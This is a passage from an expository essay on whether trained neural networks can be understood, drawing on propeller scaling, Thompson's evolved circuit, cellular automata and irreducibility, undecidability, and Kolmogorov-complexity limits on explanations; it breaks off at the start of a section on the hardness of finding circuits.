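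Ship designers learned to scale their models more exactly. Physics Today's *Clippers, yachts, and the false promise of the wave line* credits William Froude with the laws that naval architects still use to predict speed and power. The wave pattern around a model matches the ship's if speed is proportional to the square root of length. A 4-metre model of a 100-metre ship that travels at 10 metres per second should therefore move at 2 metres per second, and the ship's wave resistance is then 25³, or 15,625, times the model's. Friction depends instead on the Reynolds number, and to match the ship's, the model would have to move at 250 metres per second. Froude got round this by measuring friction separately on towed planks.

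*Dimensional analysis* finds such rules from the units alone. Suppose the thrust T of a propeller depends on its shape, its diameter D, the number of turns per second n, the flight speed V and the density of the air ρ. Only one form of equation gives thrust in newtons:

T = ρ × n² × D⁴ × f(V/nD)

The function f is unknown, but it depends on a single number, V/nD, so one curve from a wind tunnel describes propellers of that shape at every size and speed. A 3-metre propeller that makes 25 turns a second at 45 metres per second has V/nD = 0.6, as does a 1-metre model that makes 50 turns a second in a wind of 30 metres per second. If the model's thrust is 100 newtons, the full-size propeller's is 100 × (25/50)² × 3⁴, or about 2,000 newtons.

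Engineers still had to measure a separate curve for every shape. William Durand and Everett Lesley did this at Stanford University between 1916 and 1926, in a small wind tunnel they had built on campus. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), they tested 125 propellers in families that differed in blade twist and other features, and aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years. Vincenti made these tests his main example of *parameter variation*, in which engineers systematically change a device's features and record how it performs. Wikipedia's article *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* describes the method as a way to make up for a missing theory.

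Durand and Lesley could not rely on model tests alone, because the equation ignores viscosity and the compression of air near the blade tips. So they also tested five full-size propellers on an aeroplane. *Comparison of Tests on Airplane Propellers in Flight* reports that the efficiencies were close to those of the models, but thrust and power were 6 to 10% higher, a difference that a designer could correct for without knowing its cause.

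*Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* also used the catalogue of tests to look for the mechanism of the propeller, and found that under flight conditions the speed of the air behind the blades increases linearly with the speed of the tips. Smeaton had worked in a similar way. *English engineer John Smeaton's experimental method(s)* argues that he varied parameters to test hypotheses and find general maxims, as well as to get the best performance.

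Parameter variation works when only a few features matter. Durand's first round of tests used 48 propellers, which covered every combination of three values of one feature and two values of each of four others. Thirty features with two values each would require more than a billion. Nobody can test a neural network's weights this way, although researchers can vary the size of the network or the amount of training data. Rahimi's proposal to remove parts one at a time belongs to the same tradition.

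### From old machines to neural networks

LeCun's examples pair each machine with the theory that explains it, so his list could not include a technology that was never explained. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but researchers still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. An optimist can always reply that the theory is on its way, because the historical record cannot show that a theory will never come.

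It can also be hard to tell whether people understand how a machine works. In 1850 a shipbuilder would have thought that people understood hulls. The British engineer John Scott Russell believed that a ship with a hollow-curved bow would push water aside without making a bow wave. His wave-line theory dominated ship design for nearly half a century, Physics Today reports, and shaped record-setting clippers before Froude's work replaced it.

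Sometimes people develop a theory only after they change what they build. Windows on Theory compares cryptography before Claude Shannon and before Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. Cryptographers moved past that stage largely by designing new systems whose security they could argue from stated assumptions, rather than by finding a deep theory of the old ciphers. If the same happens in AI, people may come to understand some future kind of network without ever understanding today's.

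LeCun's explanation of why theorists come late is the best answer to the complaint about selection. Many technologies may lack a theory only because too few people cared about them, whereas a great many people care about neural networks. Carnot fits this pattern, since he wrote about steam engines when they were already transforming British industry, and for that reason. But importance only brings more resources for research, and centuries of interest in chess have not produced an explanation of the 549-move ending.

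The past machines also had designers. According to Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, an engineer designing an electronic circuit with no restrictions would have to consider the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Nobody can do this, so engineers divide a circuit into parts they can understand, limit how the parts affect each other, and combine them into larger parts in the same way. They build intelligible machines because they could not design any other kind. A training program has no such limitation, so designed machines are poor evidence about trained ones. Thompson's experiment is better evidence because nobody designed his circuit.

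### Thompson's evolved circuit

Thompson, of the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip of 4,096 small cells, whose functions and connections a computer can reset at any time, and limited the circuit to a corner of 10 by 10 cells. A string of 1,800 ones and zeros configured that corner, so about 10⁵⁴² circuits were possible.

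A clock to time the tones would have made the task easy, but Thompson did not provide one, and many people thought the task could not be done without it. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, 200,000 times as long.

He started with 50 random strings. A computer configured the real chip from each string, played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the output. A circuit scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two tones. An earlier scoring rule, which checked only whether the output counted as a one or a zero, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation, and the program made the other 49 by combining and randomly altering good ones. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations of 50 circuits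 take 14.5 days.

None of the first 50 circuits could do anything useful. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. Around generation 2,550, the best circuit's output had waveforms that Thompson said would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the best circuit gave a steady 5 volts for one tone and zero for the other.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held the outputs of as many as he could constant without harming the circuit's performance, which left 32. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held them constant. The circuit was also sensitive to temperature, and when he moved it to another corner of the same chip its score dropped by about 7%. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance there.

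In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published an attempt to explain the circuit. They drew it as an ordinary diagram of logic gates and found that the circuit measured how long the input stayed high, which is about 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. But the diagram also implied that the circuit settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, and did nothing until the input went low again. Within 200 nanoseconds of that, the output was correct, so the circuit had somehow timed an interval during which it was inactive.

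The researchers tested whether the chip was active while its input was high. Its power consumption fell to the resting level, and a detector for very short pulses found none. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy built from separate chips ever managed to tell the tones apart. The researchers then traced the evolutionary record back to the first ancestor that responded to the tones at all. After each high input, this ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the input had lasted.

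The final circuit used a refined version of the same trick. When the input goes low, one part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the input was high, and two other parts turn the difference in oscillation into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie on or beside the signal paths between these parts and fine-tune the delays along those paths.

Thompson and Layzell could not say what stores the length of the input. They guessed that some stray electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away while the circuit is inactive, having excluded most other possibilities, including heat from the chip itself. A user would care most about whether the circuit might suddenly go wrong after working for months. They could say that this was very unlikely, because every high input resets the whole circuit to the same state.

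The failed simulation showed that the logic diagram omitted some of the physics. An engineer who saw only the diagram, or only the simulation, might have concluded that the circuit was beyond understanding, but two people with patience and good equipment could explain most of it. The rest also seems to be unexplained for practical reasons. Layzell (1998) complained in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that test equipment can reach only a small region of such chips.

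Neural networks don't have this problem, because researchers can inspect everything in them. But like the circuit, they have no designer, and Thompson and Layzell warned that an evolved system may not divide into parts with separate jobs. Their circuit did divide this way to a useful extent, but it had only 32 working cells, so it is weak evidence about networks with billions of weights.

### The microprocessor again

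The 6502 processor is the opposite case. It has a designer and a complete explanation, and researchers can examine every part of it. Jonas and Kording still failed to recover its design, and their other tests failed in more interesting ways than the search for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Neuroscientists often look for brain cells that respond to some feature of what an animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared the counts with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. The counts for a few transistors closely matched the brightness, but none of the five they showed had a direct role in setting it. The match probably came from differences between stages of the game.

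They also averaged the switching over small regions of the chip, much as a brain scan does, and found rhythms like those in a real brain, but these were by-products of the computation. They did better with a statistical test of whether one region's activity helps to predict another's. The test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, influence the accumulator, which holds results, though in one game it missed the influence in the other direction.

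Finally, they compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns. Two followed the chip's clock signals, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The patterns were real, but someone who knew only about them would not know that the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

In an unfamiliar machine, several of these results would have passed for discoveries, so the study is a warning about apparent success as much as about failure. Jonas and Kording blame the methods and not the chip, and write that neuroscientists "would not understand it given the approaches they are currently taking". They suggest running code that isolates one operation at a time. Knowing what to look for would also have helped. An adder for single binary digits has three inputs and two outputs, so an eight-row table defines it, and an investigator could search the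 wiring for groups of transistors that match the table.

The tests were narrow because the simulated chip ran only the games' startup, not the gameplay. Even so, they show how to judge a failed analysis. Suppose a set of methods always fails on unintelligible machines but also fails on nine out of ten intelligible ones. If an investigator initially thinks a machine is equally likely to be intelligible or unintelligible, a failure raises the probability that it is unintelligible only from 50% to 53%. If the methods fail on just one in ten intelligible machines, the same failure raises it to 91%.

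Researchers can estimate how often their methods fail by testing them on machines they already understand, as Jonas and Kording recommend doing with the chip. For testing methods meant for neural networks, though, researchers should use small trained networks that someone has already explained, rather than chips designed by engineers.

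## Processes whose outcome has no shortcut

Failing to find an explanation for a system is only indirect evidence that none exists, so people who think some systems are beyond understanding often turn to mathematics for support. They usually cite results about prediction from the theory of computation. The central idea is computational irreducibility, physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes whose outcome cannot be found by any shortcut, only by working through every step.

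### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's standard examples are elementary cellular automata. Each starts with a row of cells, black (1) or white (0), and produces one new row after another by a fixed rule. The colour of a new cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, and Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight results as a binary number. Two of them are:

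Rule 90: new cell = left XOR right

Rule 30: new cell = left XOR (middle OR right)

XOR is the "exclusive or" that the small neural network computed, and OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. From a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

| Row | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |
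| 5 | 10100000101 | 11011110111 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. Each number in Pascal's triangle is the sum of the two above it, and XOR is addition that records only whether the result is odd or even. Rule 90 therefore draws Pascal's triangle with the odd numbers black and the even ones white. When t + x is even, the cell in row t, x columns to the right of the centre, matches entry k = (t + x)/2 of row t in the triangle; when t + x is odd, the cell is white. Édouard Lucas proved in the 1870s that entry k is odd exactly when every 1 in k, written in binary, lines up with a 1 in t.

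Take the cell in row 1,000,000 that lies 48,704 columns to the right of the centre. Here k is 524,352:

t = 11110100001001000000

k = 10000000000001000000

Both 1s in k have a 1 above them, so the cell is black. Two columns further right, k ends in 1 while t ends in 0, so that cell is white. Each answer takes 20 digit comparisons, whereas running the rule would require computing about 250 billion cells.

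Nobody knows a shortcut like this for Rule 30. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about its centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1:

- Does the column go on for ever without settling into a repeating pattern?
- Are black and white equally common in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell take at least about n steps of computation?

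Running the rule directly takes about n² steps. All three questions were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, the website of an amateur project on the problem.

Erica Jen made some progress on the question of repetition in 1986, when she showed that no two columns can both end up repeating. The rule also works sideways, because a cell and its right-hand neighbour, together with the cell below, determine the left-hand neighbour. Two adjacent repeating columns would therefore force every column to their left to repeat from the same row onwards. A column far enough to the left is still white for a whole period after that row, so it would have to stay white for ever, but the black left edge of the pattern moves out by one cell per row and eventually reaches it.

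This argument does not work for one column alone. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) proves that the centre column cannot become all black or all white, but leaves open whether it could start alternating between the two. The proof depends on the OR in Rule 30. Under Rule 90, which has no OR, a starting row with one black cell on each side of the centre keeps the centre white for ever.

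The only evidence that the column is balanced comes from counts. Wolfram reports 500,025,038 black cells among the first billion. A billion fair coin flips would be at least that far from an even split about one time in nine, so the count is consistent with balance but doesn't prove it.

Researchers have also ruled out some simple shortcuts, including small machines with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of n and output the nth cell. The Thue-Morse sequence, whose nth term depends on whether n has an odd or even number of 1s in binary, needs only two states. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that a machine reading the digits from the right would need at least 8,191 states for Rule 30's centre column.

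The edge of the pattern is easier. Let d_k(t) be the cell in row t that lies k places in from the right-hand edge. The rule then becomes:

d_k(t + 1) = d_k(t) XOR (d_{k−1}(t) OR d_{k−2}(t))

If the two diagonals nearer the edge repeat every p rows, then after p rows the next diagonal in has either returned to its old value or flipped, so it repeats every p or 2p rows. All the periods are therefore powers of two. Near the edge, they are short enough to predict a cell trillions of rows down, but they get longer further in. Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler gives the period of the 54th diagonal as 4,194,304 rows. The centre cell of row t is t places in from the edge, so this shortcut does not help there.

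### What mathematicians have proved about irreducibility

Let f be the rule of a process and x its starting state. The process is computationally irreducible if no program that is given x and t can work out the state after t steps in substantially less time than it takes to apply f repeatedly, t times. Savings by a constant factor don't count as substantial. For example, a program for a cellular automaton could store the results for every possible block of 30 cells and use them to jump ten rows at a time. The program must also work for every t, because for any single t it could simply contain the answer, so irreducibility is a property of the whole infinite family of questions rather than of any one of them.

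Irreducible processes exist. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some computations cannot be sped up much. Suppose a program could predict what any other program will output after t steps, in a small fraction of that time. Another program could then run the predictor on its own code and output the opposite of the prediction within t steps. The prediction would be wrong, so no such predictor exists.

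The argument extends to any system that can simulate every program efficiently. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110, another elementary automaton, can simulate any computer given the right starting row, and in 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed that it can do this without an enormous slowdown. Therefore, no method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row with as little computation as Pascal's triangle allows for Rule 90. Smaller savings are still possible, and the proof does not show that any particular starting row is hard to predict.

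No such proof exists for Rule 30, and nobody has shown that it can simulate a computer. Wolfram's wider claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is a conjecture that almost every process that isn't obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other. If he is right, irreducibility is common in nature.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Running an irreducible process for t steps reveals its outcome after t steps, though this takes a long time. Some questions have no general method of solution, however much time is available. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop.

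Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. A programmer could then write another program, D, which takes any program P and uses H to check whether P stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "yes", D runs forever, and if H outputs "no", D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong about D, so a program that is correct in every case cannot exist.

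Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever displays "hello world". To find out whether a program P stops, a programmer could write a second program that runs P without displaying anything and then displays "hello world". Running the checker on the second program would determine whether P stops. Turing had shown that no method can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. A similar construction works for any property of programs' outputs that some programs have and others lack.

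These theorems cover all programs, so they do not imply that any particular program is hard to understand. We can see what a one-line greeting program does without a general checker. Undecidability does not make a machine hard to understand either. In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described a Turing machine with 7,910 states that searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs and stops if it finds one. If a certain strong set of axioms is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove that it does.

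### Computers made of fluid

Turing's result applies to some physical systems as well as programs. Cristopher Moore showed in 1990 and 1991 that a single moving point can carry out any computation. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols and a head that reads one symbol at a time, writes a new one, changes its internal state and moves along the tape. Moore encoded the tape and head as a row of 0s and 1s with a marker in it, then turned the row into a point in a square. The symbols to the right of the marker give the digits of the point's height in base 3, with each 1 written as a 2, and the symbols to the left give its horizontal position.

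If the symbols to the right are 1, 0, 1 and then only 0s, the height is 2/3 + 0/9 + 2/27 = 0.741. Moving the marker one place to the right removes the leading digit and triples what is left, which gives 0.222. The horizontal position shrinks to a third and gains the removed digit. Each step of the computation therefore stretches a piece of the square in one direction, squeezes it in the other and moves it. The point enters a certain region exactly when the machine stops.

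This limit is stronger than the one chaos imposes. More precise measurements extend a forecast of three stars in orbit, but there is no general way to tell whether Moore's point will ever reach the region, even when its starting position is known exactly.

In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a fluid flow that moves particles in this way. They began with a reversible machine, whose every step can be undone, so that no two pieces of the square land on top of each other. They then extended the movement of the pieces to a smooth rearrangement of a whole disc, and designed a flow around a ring that carries each particle back to the disc at the place the rearrangement requires. They chose a geometry for the space, a way of measuring distances in it, that makes this flow a steady solution of the Euler equations for a frictionless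 fluid. A particle released at the right point enters a certain region if and only if the machine stops with a given output. No general method can therefore predict the paths of the flow's particles, as Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas (2021) point out in *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror*.

Real fluids are very different from these fluid computers. The 2020 flow is steady, whereas turbulence changes constantly. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) describes a fluid computer whose flows change with time, but it requires a specially built space that may have as many as 10³⁵ dimensions. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a steady flow in ordinary three-dimensional space, but it is guaranteed to keep computing only if disturbances fade quickly enough with distance.

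Friction also stops the 2020 computer. Cardona and colleagues calculated that with viscosity ν and starting speed M, a particle travels only as far in time t as it would without friction in the time:

(M/ν) × (1 − e^(−νt))

This never exceeds M/ν. If M is 1, ν is 0.01 and the machine takes one step per unit of time, it never gets past step 100. They left open whether some other flow with friction and finite energy could compute without limit.

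The encoding also needs more precision than real air allows. In a box of air one metre wide, encoding a tape with 18 symbols on one side of the marker means fixing the particle's position to within 2.6 nanometres, which is less than the average distance between air molecules, so real air could hold only a short tape. These theorems rule out a general method for answering every question about every idealised flow, but they are not evidence that the air behind a lorry is undecidable. The case against forecasting its small eddies still depends on Lorenz's argument about how errors grow.

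### A single pass and a loop

The same limits matter for neural networks. An image recogniser with 100 layers always stops, because it finishes after the hundredth layer whatever picture it receives. Every question about its outputs is also decidable, because the number of possible inputs is finite and someone could in principle try them all. This is impossible in practice, since there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white pictures of just 28 by 28 pixels, but the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which Turing's and Rice's theorems do not address.

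Strict irreducibility does not apply to a single pass either, because the number of steps is fixed. The nearest equivalent would be that no network much smaller or shallower produces the same outputs.

A chatbot's network produces a piece of a word, adds it to the text so far and runs again, until it produces a marker that ends the reply. It might never produce that marker. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved in 2019 that networks of the kind used in chatbots can simulate any Turing machine if they run in a loop with unlimited precision and memory, so Turing's and Rice's theorems apply to these idealised networks.

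A real chatbot can process only a limited amount of text at a time. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for 100,000 of them, there are about 10^500,000 possible texts of that length. If the program makes no random choices, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier text and repeat itself from there. The halting problem for such a chatbot is therefore solvable in principle, but running the program until it stops or repeats could take too long to be practical.

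### Wolfram's argument about machine learning

In August 2024 Wolfram, in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning*, argued that trained networks are beyond any overall explanation because of irreducibility. His reasoning goes as follows:

1. Even very simple programs often behave in complicated, apparently irreducible ways.
2. Training keeps whatever improves the results, whether or not anyone could understand it.
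3. So training will usually find complicated processes that happen to give the right answers.
4. Nobody can explain why such a process works, beyond tracing its steps and seeing that it does.
5. Forcing training to produce only understandable processes would exclude most of the useful ones.

He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. If someone asks why the wall has a certain pattern, the only answer is that those stones were there and fitted.

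To support this, he replaced neural networks with systems simple enough to draw. One was a "rule array", a grid in which each cell follows either Rule 4 or Rule 146. The choice of rule for each cell stands in for a neural network's weights. His program changed the rule for one randomly chosen cell at a time and kept the change unless it made the result worse. It easily reached its goal, a pattern that starts from one black cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. With cells that compute AND or XOR, the program tried 1,705 changes to find a pattern that lasts 30 steps, and 780 of those changes contributed to the result.

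Wolfram also trained an array to compute a simple step function, with the position of a black cell in the top row as the input and its position in the bottom row as the output. After 50,000 changes the array came close to the right answers. Different runs nearly always succeeded but ended with different arrays, and he could not identify a mechanism in any of them.

These experiments support the second and third steps fairly well. Blind trial and error produced working solutions, most of them unlike anything an engineer would design. A single cell of the second rule in the right place is enough for the 50-step task, but random changes did not usually produce that solution.

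The evidence for the fourth step is much weaker. Wolfram writes that the trained arrays use "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes", but he does not prove that any of these processes is irreducible. He judged whether the arrays had a mechanism mostly by looking at pictures of them. The untidy exclusive-or network and Thompson's circuit also looked meaningless, but both turned out to have a mechanism. The circuit is the closer comparison because, like the arrays, it came from random changes and selection.

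The search method also mattered. Starting from a uniform array, the program tried every possible change and chose the best one, and it found what Wolfram calls a "very 'mechanical' (if slow) path" to the lifetime he wanted. The same method got stuck on the step function.

He also used ordinary engineering to build some arrays that computed the same functions as the trained ones. People could follow how these worked with the help of a diagram. In these small cases, the understandable arrays were considerably larger than the trained ones but no less capable. He expects the disadvantage of understandable systems to be much greater for harder tasks, and Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* uses his argument to warn against laws that demand full explanations.

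Wolfram writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behaviour that do have shortcuts. The gas laws are an example. He accepts that trained networks have such pockets too, but doubts that people will learn from them what they want to know about how a network processes information.

### Predictable descriptions of unpredictable automata

Twenty years earlier, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, had looked for such pockets in all 256 elementary automata. They grouped each automaton's cells into blocks of N and sorted the possible blocks into a few types. They then checked whether the types of three neighbouring blocks always determine the type of the middle one N steps later. If so, the blocks form a simpler automaton that can be run without tracking the cells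 inside them.

Rule 146 produces rows that look random. If its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks follow Rule 128. Under that rule, a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black, so every stretch of black blocks loses one block at each end per step. A stretch of thirty blocks vanishes after 15 steps of Rule 128, which correspond to 45 steps of Rule 146.

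Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in the row above. New long black stretches therefore never form, and existing ones can only shrink, however random the rest of the pattern looks. Wolfram's first arrays mixed Rule 146 with Rule 4, and the result does not automatically carry over to such arrays.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found simplified descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 rules. They concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity, because people usually want approximate or large-scale answers, and these can be easy to get even when the details are not.

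Their evidence has important gaps. Their attempts failed for 16 rules, including Rule 30, and they couldn't tell whether the cause was a lack of computing power or something deeper. No one has proved that Rule 146 is irreducible. They knew of such a proof for only one elementary rule, Rule 110, and the fully predictable description they found for it gives almost no information, only that the sequence 01010 never appears after the starting row. *Prediction* (2010) overstates this result when it reports that Rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable".

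An artificial example shows that an irreducible system can have a useful predictable part. In it, the cellular automata Rule 110 and Rule 128 run side by side without affecting each other, so anyone who ignores the first can predict the second. The objection to Wolfram is therefore that an irreducible system can have a good explanation, not that every such system has one.

### What irreducibility implies about explanation

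Suppose Q is the set of questions about the exact state of a system after any number of steps, and R is a person who can carry out only a few thousand steps. An explanation that let R work out every answer would be a shortcut, and an irreducible system has none. Under the working definitions, such a system is therefore intrinsically unintelligible to R for those questions.

Other questions about the same system may have simple answers. If each cell in Rule 30's starting row is black or white at random, with equal chances, every later cell also has an even chance of being black, as *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) notes. Changing the leftmost starting cell that can affect a given later cell always changes that later cell's colour, so exactly half of all starting rows make it black. This fully explains the balance of colours but does not help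 predict the colour of any particular cell.

A shortcut doesn't guarantee understanding either. Tables of chess endings let people look up the result of a position without understanding why it is won or drawn. An image recogniser gives its answer after perhaps a hundred layers, so the lack of a shortcut is unlikely to be what stops people from understanding it. The larger obstacle is that millions of weights contribute to each answer, and Kolmogorov complexity is a more suitable measure of that than the number of steps.

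## Explanations too long to grasp or too hard to find

A network may be intrinsically unintelligible because every accurate explanation of it is too long to hold in mind, or practically opaque because a short one exists but is too hard to find. Mathematicians have proved theorems about how long descriptions must be and how hard they can be to find, and writers on AI have used both kinds of theorem to argue that advanced systems are beyond human understanding.

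### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings, since a program that translates one language into another has a fixed length.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ programs of at most n − 20 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2¹⁹ (524,288) can be shortened by 20 bits or more.

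Having no short description is different from having no shortcut. Rule 30 takes only a few lines to write down but has no known shortcut. A list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no short description, but anyone with the list can look up the 700,000th flip in one step. The flips also follow no pattern, so there is nothing about them to explain.

A network can have a much shorter description than its list of weights. For example, the weights of a chess network with 20 million weights fill 320 million bits at 16 bits each. If the network learned only by playing against itself, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero did in 2017, anyone who has the training program, the rules of chess and the seed of the random-number generator can regenerate the weights exactly, as long as the computer does the arithmetic in the same order. The program, rules and seed together might take up only a million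 bits.

The recipe doesn't yet explain why the network prefers a certain move. To learn that from the recipe, a person would have to run the whole training and then examine the result, so the recipe is not graspable in the sense defined earlier. For a chatbot, the recipe may not even be short, because the training text can take up more space than the weights.

Nobody can prove that a particular large network lacks a short description, either. Gregory Chaitin showed why in the 1970s. Suppose someone could prove that a particular string has a complexity of more than a million bits. A program could then search all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the string it concerns. The program would need only the axioms, a proof checker and the number one million, perhaps a few thousand bits in all. It would therefore be a short description of a string proved to have none, so if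 the axioms are consistent, no such proof exists.

Lillicrap and Kording suggested looking for a proof that some networks cannot be understood. Such a proof could not rest on a network's Kolmogorov complexity alone. It would need a further restriction, such as a limit on how long the reader may take to work out the answers.

### Legg's theorem about predictors

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, asked in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* whether a simple program could be good at predicting almost anything. He considered programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next digit. A program *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that a predictor p that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must be about that complex itself:

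K(p) > n − c

Here K is Kolmogorov complexity and c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p.

The proof uses the sequence in which every digit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess that the last digit will repeat. The first digit of the sequence is 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next and the second digit is 0. The sequence keeps alternating between 1 and 0 for ever, and the predictor gets every digit wrong even though the sequence is one of the simplest possible.

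A program can generate the contrary sequence by running the predictor and flipping its output, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 1,000 bits therefore fails on some sequence whose complexity is little more than 1,000 bits. Only a more complex predictor can learn all the sequences up to that complexity.

The bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor of about n + 2 log₂ n bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It stores the number of programs of up to n bits that produce endless output, runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have produced enough digits, and predicts the next digit from one whose output matches the data so far. He also adapts Chaitin's argument to show that, for n above roughly 1,000, nobody can prove that a particular predictor has this ability. He concludes that very powerful predictors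 are necessarily complex and that their development must become mainly experimental.

This implies less about chatbots than it seems to. Legg's predictor receives the entire sequence so far as its input, so whatever it learns from the sequence doesn't count towards its complexity. A chatbot's closest equivalent is its training program, which is short. By Legg's theorem, that program must fail to learn some fairly simple sequences, but nobody needs it to learn them all.

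Simple predictors can also learn some very complex sequences. One that looks for repetition will learn any block of digits that repeats forever, even a block of a billion coin flips. Given unlimited time, a single small predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, and no computer could produce much of any other sequence. But that predictor is too slow to be practical. The theorem still holds if complexity includes running time, because flipping a digit takes almost no time. So no short, fast program can predict everything, but there might be a short explanation of a program that predicts human text.

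### How wrong must a short explanation be?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies Kolmogorov complexity to explanations directly. He treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. His complexity gap theorem is:

If K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

If g matched f on every input, the program for g would also compute f. Then f would be no more complex than g, which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler.

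The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation is wrong for at least one input. Suppose a network reads twenty switches and reports whether exactly one is on, but gives the wrong answer for 50 combinations scattered at random. Listing these exceptions takes about 786 bits, so the rule "exactly one is on" is much simpler than the network and has to be wrong somewhere. It mispredicts the network's answer for 50 of the 1,048,576 combinations, or about 0.005%.

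Random functions are the other extreme. If coin flips decide the output for each combination of the twenty switches, the full table of outputs takes 1,048,576 bits. For nearly every such function, any explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for explanations almost as long as the table, but his proof works only up to about 18% of the table's length. The stronger claim is false, because an explanation that lists three quarters of the outputs and guesses 0 for the rest is wrong on only about an eighth of the inputs.

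A network that does well on new examples can't be computing a random function. If the right answers were random, it couldn't have learned anything about new examples from the ones it trained on. It must have learned regularities, though there may be a great many of them, like the facts about balloons and clowns.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes only a little when the inputs change a little. He approximates them by dividing the range of inputs into small cells and listing one output for each. If each input lies between 0 and 1, the outputs at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points, and the permitted error is 0.1, his method needs 64 cells for two inputs but about 1.1 trillion for ten. Some smooth functions of ten inputs need very long descriptions, but the average of the ten inputs is just as smooth and can be described in one line.

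Whether an error matters depends on which inputs produce it. Rao distinguishes the worst error on any input from the average error, which gives more weight to common inputs. If the 50 exceptions never come up in practice, the simple rule has an average error of zero. That would satisfy most users, but not an inspector looking for a hidden fault, who is interested in those rare inputs.

He concludes that no regulation can both allow unrestricted AI capabilities and obtain explanations people can understand with negligible error. How far this limits a regulator depends on whether an error of, say, 0.005% counts as negligible.

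In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) look for the least complex explanation whose error stays within a tolerance the user sets. The user also chooses the inputs on which to measure the error. The explanation of each part must be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part computes, so matching outputs is not enough. Rao's g could give the right outputs by a completely different method from the network's, in which case it would not be an adequate explanation under the working definitions.

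### Circuits that are hard to find

Even when a short explanation exists, finding it may take too much computation. Researchers who study the insides of networks often look for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that carries out some task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, analysed this problem:

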